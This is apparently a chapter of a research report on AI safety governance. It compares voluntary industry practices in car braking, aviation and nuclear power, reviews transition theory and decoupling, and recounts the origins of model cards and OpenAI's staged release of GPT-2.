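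NHTSA says it extended the deadline because 2025 models don't reliably avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) objects that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. This objection is weak, because brakes that meet the pledge can still fail the rule. A stronger objection is that carmakers have less reason to improve their brakes if regulators move the deadline whenever the technology is late. California's electric car mandate faced the same dispute.

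The pledge has led carmakers to fit automatic brakes in nearly every new American car, while the rule hasn't yet forced any carmaker to fit them. When the companies signed, NHTSA expected the pledge to make the brakes standard three years sooner than regulation could, and the lead is now at least six years. But only the rule would cover companies that never signed, require good performance at high speed and stop carmakers from dropping the feature to save money. The pledge may also have delayed the rule, since NHTSA cited it in January 2017 as one reason for rejecting a petition from consumer groups for a binding standard.

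Much of the improvement in standards in the meantime came from ratings. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019, later added a night-time version, and in 2024 introduced a higher-speed test with a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. Many current cars far exceed the pledge because manufacturers want the institute's safety awards. The government's five-star ratings have changed more slowly. NHTSA postponed tougher criteria by a year in 2025 after carmakers complained that it hadn't published the test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

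### Crew training and incident reports in aviation

For decades, airlines learned about safety mainly from crashes. When pilots forgot to lower the landing gear, for example, the industry added warning systems, as *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* recounts. By the 1970s, aircraft were reliable enough that many of the remaining accidents came from how crews worked together.

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low but didn't warn him firmly enough. The jet ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American investigators recommended teaching captains to consult their crews and junior crew members to speak up. NASA held a workshop for airlines in 1979, and United started a full training programme in 1981.

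Some pilots mocked the training, now called crew resource management, as charm school. Opinion shifted as crews began to say it saved lives. In 1989 a United jet lost all its normal flight controls over Iowa, and its crew, with help from an off-duty instructor, steered it to a runway by varying the engines' thrust. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived, which the captain credited to the training. American regulators made the training compulsory for large airlines in the 1990s. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets standards for air travel, also requires airlines to train crews in human performance.

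Confidential incident reporting began after one airline's warning failed to reach another. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then share what they learn so that other airlines are warned. Pilots benefit from reporting because those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection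 doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Many countries copied the system, and some types of report later became compulsory. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the European Union's 2014 law on reporting and sharing aviation incidents as a possible model for AI.

It is hard to say how many lives either practice has saved. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but engines, navigation and air traffic control improved too. The number of incident reports isn't a reliable measure, because it can rise when flying gets more dangerous or when pilots report more honestly.

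### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there had made a similar mistake, but the results were less serious because the reactor was running at low power. As with the TWA crash, the people who needed the lesson hadn't received it.

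The accident released little radiation but damaged the whole industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how the public and regulators turned against nuclear power, which cut profits and slowed construction. Even companies that had run their plants well suffered. They concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and would have to police one another.

US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognize a badly run plant. INPO also collects good practices and grades each plant. Chief executives see one another's grades at a private yearly meeting, so an executive whose plant gets a poor grade is embarrassed in front of the people whose businesses that plant puts at risk.

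INPO can bring financial and regulatory pressure on companies as well as embarrass them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the plant owners, sells policies only to INPO members and considers INPO's inspections when setting premiums. The federal regulator can also revoke a plant's licence. In one case INPO gave the regulator damaging information about a company, whose chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. Some scholars argue that the system keeps working only because companies fear stricter regulation if it fails.

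Insurance alone hadn't been enough. Before 1979, another insurer already covered the plants against claims from the public, and since 1975 American operators had been required to help pay for one another's worst accidents. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concedes that sceptics have a point, though nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without the earlier insurer. Trout sees the comparison as evidence that mutual insurers handle shared risks better than insurers that answer to outside shareholders, but a simpler explanation is that the 1979 accident frightened everyone.

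Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but federal rules tightened in the same period, so the decline can't be attributed to INPO alone.

Pressure from peers can also hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging details about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Outside regulators are needed partly because an industry protecting its shared reputation has an incentive both to make its members safer and to keep their failures quiet.

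### What carries over to AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories to draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can make frontier AI safer by using companies' own expertise and resources, without burdening them excessively. Five of their recommendations are for industry bodies and two are for national regulators. Other researchers who apply nuclear safety rules to AI are also "quite optimistic", according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

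The histories of INPO and the braking pledge support the claim that voluntary action can achieve a lot, but they also suggest that it works best under conditions AI companies only partly share.

Accidents prompted most of these practices, and frontier AI had not had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island when Trout wrote. Developers would have to learn from near misses instead, as airlines do. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In a later brief, the Forum (2026) says the field is still in the early stages of building channels for this.

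Near misses are also harder to recognise in AI. An aircraft that almost hits a mountain has clearly had a near miss, but if a model gives a tester part of a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, experts may disagree about whether the missing parts matter. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points out that people disagree far more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about standards for aircraft.

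AI developers also release new models much faster than regulators or industry bodies have usually worked. The braking pledge took seven years to reach its first target, and crew training took about two decades to go from the Portland crash to a requirement for large American airlines. A test written for one AI model may be too easy for the next. Some practices should last longer. Crew training and confidential reporting have stayed in use through several generations of aircraft because how people raise and share problems changes less than the technology does. For tests that go out of date, the IIHS ratings are a better model than the pledge, since the institute can make them harder without asking carmakers to sign anything new.

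Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. In 1979 most American power companies had a regional monopoly, so they could share their mistakes with each other without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a detailed report of a weakness could help a competitor or an attacker. Trout adds that competition law and mutual distrust make cooperation harder. Developers could partly address this by sending reports to a trusted outsider who removes the identifying details, as NASA does in aviation. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one a report came from.

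In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies also neglect to prepare together for a failure, because much of the benefit would go to others. Their policies focus much more on preventing harm than on how companies would coordinate if prevention failed.

Companies that stay outside a voluntary agreement, including foreign ones, can weaken it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes voluntary governance as a floor that binds only those who sign. Lawfare noted that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but that the Forum lacked compulsory membership and government oversight. The gap matters even if every developer means well. Suppose each one has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one releases such a model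 is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*

where *n* is the number of developers. With one developer it is 5%, and with ten it is about 40%. Real companies' errors probably overlap, because they use similar tests, which would make the figure for ten lower.

Safety practices in the older industries spread to foreign companies. Japanese and German carmakers joined the braking pledge because they wanted to sell cars in the United States. Countries that want their airlines to fly abroad have reason to meet international standards. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, nuclear operators around the world set up their own version of INPO. Access to a large market could give governments similar influence over AI developers. It would give them less influence over the use of open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's help.

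Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could inspect its members, pay for safety research and charge careless companies more, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. The proposal would help Trout's own industry. Its weakness is that the insurance would be hard to price. Nuclear insurers covered reactors with known designs and could inspect the same plant year after year, whereas an AI insurer would have to set a premium for a model that its developer might replace within months. The AI insurance available in 2025 covered small and medium-sized product accidents, not catastrophes.

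## The theory of transitions and its critics, 1998 to today

In the 1990s a group of scholars, many of them Dutch, began to look for general patterns in the histories of technologies such as steamships and wind turbines. They hoped governments could use these patterns to speed up the change to cleaner technology.

### Strategic niche management

Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, in *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998), observed that people had plenty of ideas for cleaner ways to travel and farm, but hardly anyone sold a version that worked well at an acceptable price. They proposed strategic niche management, which means setting up or steering protected spaces where people try an unfinished technology in real use and find out whether it is worth having, then gradually removing the protection. Governments, firms or groups of committed users can do this.

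*Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys* (Schot and Geels, 2008) reviews the first ten years of this work and describes three processes that help a niche grow: shared expectations, networks and learning. To see how these might work in AI, suppose a few biologists have written a test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

Expectations attract money and guide people's choice of what to work on. They help more when they are widely shared, specific and backed by results. For example, biologists can design tests around the expectation that next year's models may be able to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes, but the broader expectation that AI could be dangerous in biology gives them little guidance.

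Networks supply staff, money and allies. A good network is broad enough to include outsiders who question the group's assumptions. It is also deep, meaning its members can commit their own organisations. An employee of an AI company who attends every workshop but has no say over launches adds little depth.

Learning includes collecting facts, such as how many questions a model answers correctly, but Schot and Geels put more weight on learning that changes people's assumptions. For example, the biologists might discover that written questions are a poor measure of whether a novice can do the work at a laboratory bench, and redesign the test.

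Researchers compared these ideas with trials in transport, energy, farming and sanitation, mostly in Western Europe. Many led to little. Their organisers tended to concentrate on making the technology work, and they treated users as consumers whose wishes were already fixed. Some trials had too few outsiders, so nobody questioned the assumptions behind them. Others lacked resources because they had too few people from established organisations.

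Several of the approach's founders admitted in a 2002 book that they had been "over-optimistic". Niches took longer to grow than expected, often five years or more, and experiments seldom changed companies' plans.

Later researchers studied series of trials, because even a failed project can help the next one if someone passes on the lessons. Shell did this in the Netherlands in the late 1990s by taking part in most of the country's solar projects. Trade associations and professional societies can do it too, though competitors may prefer to keep their findings secret. In AI, an outside evaluator that works for several companies could pass on lessons in the same way if its contracts let it share what it learns.

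Protection can also last too long, because people who never face ordinary demands may build something that can't meet them. For example, a safety test that researchers run at leisure on last year's models may be useless to an engineer who has three days before a launch.

### Four pathways

Early work on niches implied that a new technology grows from below until it replaces the old one. Berkhout, Smith and Stirling objected in 2004 that change can also begin inside the regime or in the landscape. Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, accept that some early work had this bias and describe four routes a transition can take. The route depends on whether an innovation is ready when outside pressure reaches the regime, and whether it competes with the regime or can become part of it.

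| Pathway | State of the innovation | Outside pressure | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Not ready | Moderate | Established organisations change direction and survive | Dutch cities move from cesspools to sewers |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Not ready | Large, sudden and from several directions | The regime breaks down, and several innovations compete until one wins | American cities move from horses to cars |
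| Technological substitution | Ready, and competes with the regime | Strong | Newcomers replace established firms | British shipping moves from sail to steam |
| Reconfiguration | Ready, and can become part of the regime | Contributes, but the innovations' effects on each other matter more | Established firms adopt innovations to solve local problems, then rearrange the system around them | American factories move to mass production |

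Without outside pressure, the regime carries on and improves in small steps. Pressure that builds slowly, as climate change does, may push an industry along several of these routes in turn, usually starting with transformation.

Geels and Schot suggest four signs that an innovation is ready. Its makers have settled on a standard design, powerful organisations support it, its price and performance have improved and should improve further, and it has more than 5% of the market. Geels and Schot concede that judging readiness isn't entirely objective.

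Of the four examples, the Dutch sewers are the closest to AI safety, because outsiders demanded protection that the people in charge were reluctant to pay for. In the 1850s doctors linked infectious diseases to overflowing cesspools and to waste in streets and canals. City governments played down the problem, partly to keep taxes low for the middle classes, who had the vote. Industry then drew more workers into slums without sanitation, and Pasteur's work on microbes explained how disease spread. The doctors worked with engineers who could design alternatives. Some cities began collecting human waste to sell as fertiliser, but on too small a scale to solve the problem. By the 1890s people had come to see filth as a moral disgrace, and wider voting rights gave politicians a reason to care about workers' living conditions. City governments stayed in charge throughout, and The Hague built sewers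 in 1893, followed by Amsterdam in 1914, about sixty years after the doctors' first warnings.

Reconfiguration changes more of the system. American factories first used electricity for lights and fans, and later for motors that drove individual machines. The machines no longer had to stand along a shaft turned by a steam engine, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied 5% of the power in American industry in 1899 and 25% in 1909. Ford then combined electric motors with the assembly line and other existing techniques to create mass production.

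AI companies absorb safety practices instead of being replaced by them, so transformation and reconfiguration are the more likely routes. Reconfiguration requires a company to rearrange its work around a practice, for example by setting launch dates only after its red team has reported.

### Fitting the rules or changing them

*What is protective space?* (Smith and Raven, 2012) divides the protection of a niche into shielding, nurturing and empowering. Shielding keeps ordinary commercial pressures away from an innovation. People can find a place where these pressures are already weak, as the first users of solar panels did in areas without power lines, or create protection, for example with a subsidy. Nurturing covers the expectations, networks and learning of strategic niche management.

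Smith and Raven distinguish two ways of empowering an innovation, which means helping it succeed outside its niche. In *fit and conform*, supporters improve the innovation until it can compete under existing rules, as engineers do when they make electric cars as cheap as petrol cars. In *stretch and transform*, they change the rules in its favour, as a government does when it taxes exhaust fumes.

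A model card is an example of fit and conform. A developer can write one after making all its decisions and publish it with the other launch material, and nobody in the company loses any authority. A frontier safety policy is an example of stretch and transform, at least if the company intends to follow it, because a test result can then force the company to postpone a launch.

The same practice can fit the existing rules or change them, depending on how it is designed and used. A frontier safety policy with thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them fits the existing rules. A model card could change the rules if large customers refused to buy any model whose card an outsider hadn't checked.

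Supporters of a new practice therefore face a trade-off, since companies tend to accept most easily the versions that require the least change. Organic food began with dedicated green activists and reached a wider public when supermarkets adapted some of the activists' methods, without having to share their other views about farming.

### Why organisations copy one another

Theories of niches explain how a practice develops better than they explain why a company adopts one whose benefits it can't judge. Sociologists had already studied such adoption in other organisations. DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983) describes three processes that make organisations more alike: coercion, imitation and professional standards.

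Coercion comes from governments and from others with power over an organisation, such as a customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Imitation is common when people are unsure what to do. A new AI company that doesn't know what a good safety policy looks like may copy a successful rival's. Professional standards spread through training and careers, because people who learned the same methods take them from one employer to the next. A safety researcher who changes jobs may expect the new company to do red teaming simply because competent companies do.

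*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews four decades of research on these ideas. Imitation has received the most attention, possibly because it is the easiest to study with statistics. One study of a large bank found that it copied prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives. Controversial practices seem to spread differently. Briscoe and Safford found that such a practice began to spread quickly after a former opponent adopted it, because this showed others that the dispute was fading. If AI companies behave the same way, a safety practice may spread more when a former opponent adopts it than when another supporter does.

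The claim that organisations become more alike is hard to test because researchers disagree about what should become similar. A study of British public organisations found that most complied with outside pressure, but found much less evidence that they were converging on the same practices. Similarly, AI companies could all publish safety policies and still test for different dangers. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that after three decades it is still hard to say how much support the theory has.

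### Why organisations decouple

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offer an explanation for rules that have little effect on daily work. Organisations set up departments, policies and procedures partly because the public, the courts and the professions expect a proper organisation to have them. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths because people accept them without checking whether they improve results. An organisation that meets them gains trust and resources even if its results don't improve.

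A rule that pleases outsiders can get in the way of the work, and different outsiders can want incompatible things. Decoupling solves both problems because the organisation keeps the rule but lets its staff work as they see fit. Managers leave difficult matters to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it. They expect managers to minimise inspection because it would expose the gap between the rule and the work. Outsiders often cooperate because they too prefer to assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

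Decoupling need not involve fraud. Meyer and Rowan point out that employees who believe in the organisation often work hard outside formal procedures to make things turn out well. A safety researcher might persuade an engineer over lunch to fix a flaw, even though the official review changed nothing.

Some kinds of work are easier to decouple than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car and sue its maker, but it is much harder to prove that a school has produced a defective graduate. AI models are probably more like graduates than cars, because people disagree about which tests a safe model should pass.

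The research that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review gives some idea of when to expect decoupling. Among American companies that adopted long-term pay plans for chief executives, late adopters were less likely than early ones to put the plans into effect. Organisations also decouple more when they distrust whoever is pressing them to change, or when their top executives are powerful enough to resist the board. They decouple less when influential people are committed to the result, or when someone is likely to check.

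Strong coercion can itself encourage decoupling, so a law that requires companies to have a safety policy may produce more policies without making companies follow them. The findings on monitoring suggest that such a law would work better if it also let someone inspect what companies do, though most of this evidence comes from matters such as executive pay and corporate governance, which are very different from AI testing.

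### Objections and replies

In *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions* (2011), Geels answered seven objections to the three-level model of niche, regime and landscape. One was that researchers can't agree on where a regime begins and ends. Berkhout, Smith and Stirling had noted that an electricity regime could mean a single fuel or everything from power stations to household use, so the same change might look revolutionary or trivial depending on the definition. Geels and Schot reply that researchers should first decide what they are studying, then identify its three levels. This is sensible advice, but two researchers can follow it and still reach different conclusions. For example, compulsory outside testing would be a major change in a study of how frontier developers release models, but a minor one in a study of the whole AI economy.

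Critics also said that the model neglected power. Smith, Stirling and Berkhout (2005) called it "overly functionalistic", meaning that it treated regime change as mechanical and understated the role of people's choices and conflicts. Geels and Schot answer that regimes consist of rules that people use, fight over and rewrite, although they admit that a one-page summary of a fifty-year change leaves out most of the people. In 2007 Shove and Walker asked who wins and who loses when somebody steers a transition. Schot and Geels call this a good question and concede that it is easy to underplay politics. They also worry that too much self-questioning could paralyse policymakers, which may be justified but doesn't answer Shove and Walker's question.

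Geels later conceded more to critics. In a 2014 article, Geels examined how coal, gas and nuclear companies in Britain resisted change. *Disruption and low-carbon system transformation* (2017), also by Geels, acknowledged that research on conflicts between niches and regimes favours niche advocates' viewpoint and should look more closely at what established firms do. Budukis, in the master's thesis *An Outlook on the Multi-Level Perspective* (2023), argues that the model still exaggerates the role of technology and downplays the power of established interests. Neglecting that power would be a serious omission in AI, because the companies that adopt a safety practice often write its first version themselves.

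Genus and Coles (2008) criticized researchers for mostly studying technologies that had succeeded and for relying too heavily on histories written by others. Research on strategic niche management partly addresses the first criticism, since it includes many disappointing trials. Geels and Schot warn that a transition may fail at any point, but the examples they use for their four pathways are all successes.

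The most damaging objection is that the theory explains events only after they have happened, when almost any crisis can be counted as landscape pressure. Geels and Schot defend their model as a process theory, which explains an outcome by the order and timing of events instead of measuring the effect of each cause separately. Historians work in much the same way, so the defence is fair when the model is used to explain the past.

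The model is harder to defend as a guide to the future. Schot and Geels admit that researchers had used strategic niche management mainly to evaluate finished cases, and had not applied it to projects under way. Geels and Schot's pathways don't always fit the past either. Their example of de-alignment, in which several innovations are supposed to compete for a long time, is the American move from horses to cars. But electric trams quickly took over, growing from 16% of American street railways in 1890 to 97% in 1902, and only later lost to cars. They therefore call the case a mixture of pathways.

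Answering critics has also made the theory harder to refute. *Socio-technical transitions to sustainability* (Geels, 2019) reviews seven elaborations of the model, on subjects such as power, culture and grassroots innovation. Each may describe the world better, but they also add possible explanations, which let the theory fit more outcomes.

### Applying the theory to AI safety practices

Few published works appear to apply the theory to AI, and those that do mostly concern AI as a whole. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, treats AI as one very large regime in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes technical capability possible, and capability may or may not raise productivity. For Herrera, the main danger is that these parts grow at different speeds, for example when investors put in money much faster than companies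 learn to use AI profitably. Herrera regards checks on the safety of individual systems as necessary but too narrow. The paper offers a set of concepts for others to test and illustrates them briefly with Spain and Chile.

Applying the theory to a single practice such as red teaming is therefore an interpretation. It also stretches the theory, because Geels and Schot count a change as a transition only if it reaches users, regulators and suppliers as well as the firms in one industry. The theory fits better when AI companies' own safety teams invent new tests, because Geels accepts in his 2017 article that established firms sometimes develop niche innovations themselves.

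Geels argues that clean energy needs public policy because the market rewards it too little. This suggests that voluntary safety practices will also struggle to become norms without some government help.

Several findings would count against the interpretation. If practices that already had a tested format and powerful supporters do no better after a security scare or a new law than practices people improvise in response, readiness doesn't explain why practices spread. If practices that can delay a launch spread as quickly as those that only add a document, or if companies carry them out as fully, Smith and Raven's distinction is of little use here. And if late adopters that nobody inspects follow their policies as faithfully as everyone else, the research on decoupling doesn't apply to AI.

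These tests are fair only if researchers judge a practice's readiness before looking at what happened to it. The 5% market share threshold suggested by Geels and Schot is too low to show readiness in an industry with ten frontier developers, because the first adopter already makes up 10%. An agreed format, committed supporters and a falling cost are better signs.

The theory also has to work better than the simpler explanation that cheap practices spread and expensive ones don't. The most informative cases would be those where the two explanations predict different outcomes. Fishbone diagrams may be one, since they cost little and have hardly spread in AI. An even better test would be an expensive practice that companies adopted after a shock because a few people had already worked out how to do it.

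## The first model cards and the staged release of GPT-2, 2018 to 2019

In October 2018 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card with each model they release. The practice spread from company to company and is still in use. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. It released the full model within nine months and took a different approach with its next large model.

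### The model card

Model cards were a response to failures that developers hadn't noticed. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems couldn't detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, pointed out that errors like these were discovered only after companies had deployed the models and people had complained. Buyers couldn't check beforehand because most models came with little or no information about where they failed.

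A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure. For example, a face detector that missed 2% of 900 light-skinned people and 30% of 100 dark-skinned people would miss 48 of the 1,000 people overall, or only 4.8%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each group, and for combinations such as older women. They noted that crash testers had introduced female dummies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

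Timnit Gebru worked on both model cards and a related proposal, datasheets for datasets, which covers the data that developers use to train and test models. The idea for datasheets came from electronics, where manufacturers supply components with a sheet of test results.

The model card template has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled it in for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

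| Section | What the developer states | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and what type it is | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Fun uses, such as adding cartoon smiles; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
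| Metrics | Measures of performance and reasons for choosing them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Data used for testing | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details, or a minimum if the data are secret | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and combination of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both |
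| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and attempts to reduce them | The photographs show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No data on skin type; only two gender categories |

The smile detector's overall error rates all lay between 4% and 14%, but the results by group were less even. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. These are different errors:

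false discovery rate = false alarms / all faces labelled "smiling"

false negative rate = missed smiles / all faces that are really smiling

A model can have the same false positive and false negative rates in two groups but different false discovery rates if people in one group smile more often. Suppose it misses 10% of smiles and sees a smile in 10% of unsmiling faces in both groups. Where 60 people out of 100 are smiling, it labels 54 faces as smiling correctly and 4 wrongly, a false discovery rate of about 7%. Where only 30 out of 100 are smiling, it labels 27 correctly and 7 wrongly, and the rate is about 21%. This difference may explain the result for older men, or the model may be less accurate on their faces. Mitchell and colleagues suggested more training on pictures of older men, and recommended the model for tasks such as finding happy moments in a photo album, where detecting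 a smile matters more than confirming that there isn't one.

Their other example was a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by the fifth version its developers had made the results much more even. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a card at launch might have led the team to find the problem sooner. That is plausible, but the example can't confirm it because they wrote the card after the developers had made these improvements.

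"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that the format's main weakness was that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. It said cards were unlikely, at least soon, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. It also allowed companies to leave out trade secrets. For these reasons, it also recommended outside audits.

Adoption began slowly. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in November 2019, which warned against any use that needs the text to be true. Later that month, *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) announced Google Cloud's first two cards, for face detection and object detection. The business software company Salesforce added a card to its language model CTRL in April 2020, and credited Google's work in *Model Cards for AI Model Transparency* (2020). Collecting the information for a card took time, so Google released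 free software to help, which *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (Shukla, 2020) describes. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) later analysed 32,000 model cards.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for several coherent paragraphs. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

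In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2, because people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the risks.

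In its February announcement, OpenAI promised more discussion in six months but gave no schedule for releasing larger versions. In May, when it published the second size, it began to describe its approach as staged release. MIT Technology Review treated this as a change of position. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the whole sequence as a staged release from the start.

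| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help researchers build detectors |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

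### What OpenAI looked for between releases

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. A few people described plans to misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had the skill or resources to carry them out, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that publicly warning about misuse can also encourage people to consider it. Watching forums couldn't reveal what organised criminals or governments were doing in private, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2.

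Four universities and research centres studied the larger versions before the public could use them. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. The average credibility score was 6.07 out of 10 for the second-smallest version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more willing to release the full model.

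Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism gave GPT-2 extra training on writings from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each. The extra training also made the text harder for an existing detector to catch. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

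OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but when few posts are machine-written, most of those it flags can still be by people. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 social media posts come from GPT-2 and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 95 of the machine-written posts and 495 of the human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts are by people. At 99.9% accuracy, roughly what OpenAI thought a working detector would need, about 9% of the flagged posts would be by people. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgment and other clues, such as how quickly an account posts.

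The partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, though only on safety grounds. A partner that depends on a company for access also has a reason not to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors needn't fear losing it.

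In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the third model size, could change its plan to release the full model. Neither did, and OpenAI released it in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and other organisations had already published larger models. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give other developers a full example to learn from.

Staged release passed part of the decisions test, since OpenAI held back a model it could have published. It is less clear that the monitoring affected OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had listed factors it would weigh, such as ease of use and the chance of replication, but did not specify a result that would stop the next release. Even the finding about extremist propaganda did not stop it. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay helped or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

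### The argument over withholding

Many language researchers were annoyed. Some thought GPT-2 was just a larger version of an earlier model and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. In tweets collected by the programming site Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl said that secrecy made the model seem more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and The Next Web blamed the briefings for the wave of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release.

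The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special was the weaker part of this criticism. Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, cited a test of predicting words from long passages. GPT-2 scored a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, of 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99 and human scores between 1 and 2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, argued that the public cares about what a technology can do, whether or not the method is new.

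*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (Zhang, 2019, in The Gradient) made a more careful case for release. Zhang argued that technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, call for secrecy, but technologies that deceive people lose much of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop made altering them easy, and people became more sceptical. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would follow OpenAI's example and end a culture of sharing that had helped the field advance quickly. Zhang would have accepted a short delay to the release if it had a fixed end date.

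Zelikman doubted the comparison with Photoshop. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so fake text undermines something more basic. Someone could use a model like GPT-2 to post thousands of varied comments in support of a cause, and even readers who knew this was possible couldn't tell which were real. I find it hard to see how general scepticism would solve that.

 It would also discredit the real comments.

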